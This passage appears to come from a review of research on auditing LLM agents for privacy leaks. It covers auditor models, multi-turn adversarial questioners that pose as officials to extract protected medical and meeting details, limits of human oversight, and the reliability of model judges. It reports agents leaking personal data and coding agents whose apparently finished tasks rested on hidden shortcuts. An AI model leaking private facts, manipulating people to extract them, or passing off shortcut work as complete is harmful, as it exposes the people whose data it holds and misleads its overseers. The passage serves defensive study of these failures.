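An audit during a task can prevent leaks as well as record them. *AgentPrivArena* (Wang and Zhang, 2026) ran agents on 389 tasks with working email, chat and calendar software. A second model, the auditor, read everything the agent read and listed the personal facts in it, noting whom each fact was about and who was meant to receive it. When the agent tried to send something, the auditor let each fact through, replaced it with a vaguer version or blocked it.

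When an auditor enforced rules on the agents, the share of tasks with a leak fell from 46.8% to 17.8%, and the agents' average helpfulness barely changed. Giving agents the same kinds of rules as instructions, without an auditor, left leaks in about 41% of tasks. Replacing GPT-5.4 as the auditor with a version of Grok that did not reason before answering raised leakage by 6 to 10 percentage points, while changing the agent under the same auditor made no significant difference.

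The auditor listed only 70.5% of the protected facts the agent had read. Wang and Zhang regard this as the main limit on the method, because the auditor can't stop a fact it never listed. A conclusion that depends on a calendar, a contact card and a web search would probably be harder to list than a fact the agent had read, because the auditor would first have to infer it.

### Leaks that build up over a conversation

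*Disclosure Audits for LLM Agents* (Das, Sandler and Fioretto, 2025) tested what a persistent questioner can extract from an agent that holds someone's records. Each item in the records is labeled to show whether the agent may disclose it. A second model poses as an insurance official or a job interviewer and has up to 100 turns to draw out one protected item, changing its approach after each reply. A third model, the auditor, checks the conversation after every turn.

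The questioner obtained a patient's family medical history in up to 75% of 20 cases. An older attack that made each attempt without using earlier replies succeeded in 15%. In the interview scenario, two older attacks obtained nothing, while the new ones obtained details of confidential meetings in 35% or 45% of cases, depending on the strategy. Without an adversary, the agents typically finished their tasks in two to five turns and leaked nothing. An auditor who sampled only ordinary conversations, or who used only the older attacks on the interview agent, would have passed an agent that leaked under better questioning.

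Some leaks required an inference. In one conversation, the agent mentioned that a patient took the antidepressant sertraline, and the questioner correctly inferred depression. To measure such leaks, Das and colleagues had the questioner's model guess the diagnosis 20 times from varied versions of the conversation. They counted a leak if at least 90% of the guesses gave the same correct diagnosis, which happened for 70% of patients. But the questioner also made wrong guesses about every patient who had no mental health condition.

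They call an auditor sound if every flag corresponds to a real leak, and complete if it eventually flags every leak. For family history, their auditor caught 28 of 30 explicit leaks and raised no false alarms. However, it had access to the true answer, which makes a leak much easier to recognize. Someone auditing a real agent often doesn't know whether the user has depression, so they can't tell a correct inference from a confident mistake.

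### What people notice

People are poor at foreseeing what a model can infer, even from a few sentences. Wang, Taft and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond PII*, showed 240 people in the United States short invented comments and asked which of eight attributes, such as age, income or location, a model could infer from each. They did only slightly better than chance. After learning the answer, they tried to rewrite the text to prevent the inference and succeeded in 28% of cases, better than a tool built to remove personal information but worse than ChatGPT. Most people paraphrased, which was the least effective strategy. Replacing details with general terms or adding ambiguity worked better.

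Wang and colleagues mostly chose texts that supported a single inference. Anticipating what an agent could infer from a mailbox is probably much harder, because a mailbox contains thousands of messages, many written by other people, and the user would have to imagine how the agent might combine them with a calendar.

Asking the user to approve every access doesn't solve this problem. The agents in Wang and Zhang's test read records about four times per task, so a user giving an agent ten tasks a day would face about 40 requests. Considering each for 30 seconds would take 20 minutes a day, and many people would rather choose "always allow", as Matt Robb did before Muse gave out his address. Each request also covers only one access, so even a patient user would still be authorizing sources one at a time. Kochar and colleagues' warning about people who click "agree" without thinking is plausible,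 but none of the studies here measured how attention to an agent's requests declines as they accumulate.

*The Oversight Fallacy* (Passi and Singh, 2026), a primer from the research institute Data Society, draws on fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory that tests coding agents. After an agent finishes, the team examines its outputs, logs and records of each step. Some tasks that looked complete proved, on closer review, to rest on a shortcut or misaligned data.

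Passi and Singh argue that a person can supervise an agent only with enough knowledge of its limits, a view of what it is doing, real control over it and time to intervene, so a pause button alone isn't enough. Reliable agents can be harder to supervise than unreliable ones because people become complacent. Their work on scientific tasks is qualitative, so it gives no detection rate. Still, if specialists with full logs have to look closely to find a shortcut the agent took, an ordinary user who sees a series of pop-up requests is unlikely to notice an unstated inference.

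### Models as judges of other models

Guo and colleagues' agents produced 56,160 runs, far too many for people to read, so a language model decided which ones leaked. The other large benchmarks also rely on model judges. Researchers often measure how well two judges agree with Cohen's kappa:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the share of cases on which the judges agree, and pₑ is the share on which they would agree by chance. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance agreement. Guo and colleagues' judge agreed with a person on 46 of 50 tasks, or 92%. They would have agreed on about 53% by chance, so kappa is 0.83. This is a good result, but the sample is small, and the true agreement rate could plausibly be anywhere from 81% to 97%. Qiao and colleagues' reviewers agreed with their judge about as often.

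An expert checked 100 of the leaks flagged by El Yagoubi and colleagues' system and confirmed 94. Like the analysts' check of SCAN-MCP's reports, this measures false alarms but not how many leaks the system missed. On labeled passages, El Yagoubi and colleagues' judge missed 7.4% of leaks and wrongly flagged 4.8% of clean passages. They call their leakage rates lower bounds because of the misses, but at these error rates that holds only if at least about 39% of passages leak. Below that, false alarms outnumber misses. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's 3.3% leakage rate for final answers is lower than the judge's false-alarm rate, so some of those leaks may not be real.

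Judges also agree less when a disclosure is subtle. In Wang and Zhang's study, kappa between pairs of judges was 0.82 to 0.87 where the verdict was easy, but 0.61 to 0.71 for runs under their recommended audit, probably because many of the remaining messages contained vaguer versions of private facts. No human checked those verdicts. The method of judging can matter more than the choice of judge. Ngong and colleagues found violations in 53% of GPT-5's scenarios by searching for keywords and in 82% with a model judge, but didn't compare either figure with human verdicts.

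Models often help decide what counts as private, which is a more basic problem. In Guo and colleagues' study, GPT-5.4 drafted the list of items to protect in each task and later judged the runs. A model also played three people with different attitudes to privacy, who all had to agree on each item. A human reviewer accepted 94.3% of a sample of the protected items, so the list is mostly reasonable. But the reviewer thought that hotel staff could appropriately learn some of a guest's preferences. Personal preferences had one of the highest leakage rates in the benchmark, so some of those recorded leaks may reflect disagreement about what is appropriate to share.

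To catch an inference, the judge has to do the same kind of reasoning as the agent it is judging. If it misses the link between a lunch and a recruiter, it will approve a message from which a better-informed manager could work out the job search. Giving the judge the expected conclusion helps it notice that conclusion but not unlisted ones, and may lead it to read the conclusion into vague hints. Researchers can partly avoid relying on the judge's reasoning by asking the people concerned, as Radway and colleagues did, or by having human readers guess from the agent's message alone.

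### Sampling, bounding and certifying

An audit can estimate how often leaks occur in a sample of tasks, set an upper bound on the risk, or certify that something did not happen.

Most of these studies support only an estimate, and none sampled the tasks that real users give to agents connected to their own accounts. Guo and colleagues give a 95% confidence interval of 29.6% to 35.5% for Claude Opus 5 in Claude Code, but it applies to tasks like theirs, which they selected because another agent had leaked on them. El Yagoubi, Ngong, Zhang and their colleagues estimate rates for invented scenarios, as do Wang and Zhang for their auditor. Wang and colleagues' survey estimates how well people foresee inferences from short texts.

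Das and colleagues' audit supports a lower limit on risk. If their questioner can extract a secret in 75% of cases, a determined attacker could do at least as well against the same agent in those cases. Failed attacks don't set an upper limit, because a stronger questioner might succeed. When Das and colleagues gave one of their questioners a larger model, its success rate rose from 65% to 90%.

Setting an upper limit on how often an agent leaks information requires a random sample of its actual work. If an auditor checks *n* such tasks and finds no leaks, the leakage rate is below about 3/*n* with 95% confidence, because a higher rate would have produced at least one leak more than 95% of the time. Three hundred clean tasks put the rate below about 1%, which still allows up to 36 leaks a year for someone who gives an agent ten tasks a day. A limit of one leak a year requires about 11,000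 clean tasks, or about 11,800 if the judge misses 7.4% of leaks. At ten minutes each, a person could check 11,000 tasks in a little under a working year, whereas checking every combination of twenty sources would take 84 years. The result would cover only disclosures, and only until the user connected another source or the company changed the model.

Audits can prove that some narrowly defined things did not happen. Zhang and colleagues' software can establish that a listed item did not appear in the data that tools returned during a particular run, if the log is complete and the item has a recognizable form. An auditor with a full log can also prove that an agent never opened the user's search history, but not that it never inferred the job search, because a location history or an email from the recruiter could have supported the same conclusion.
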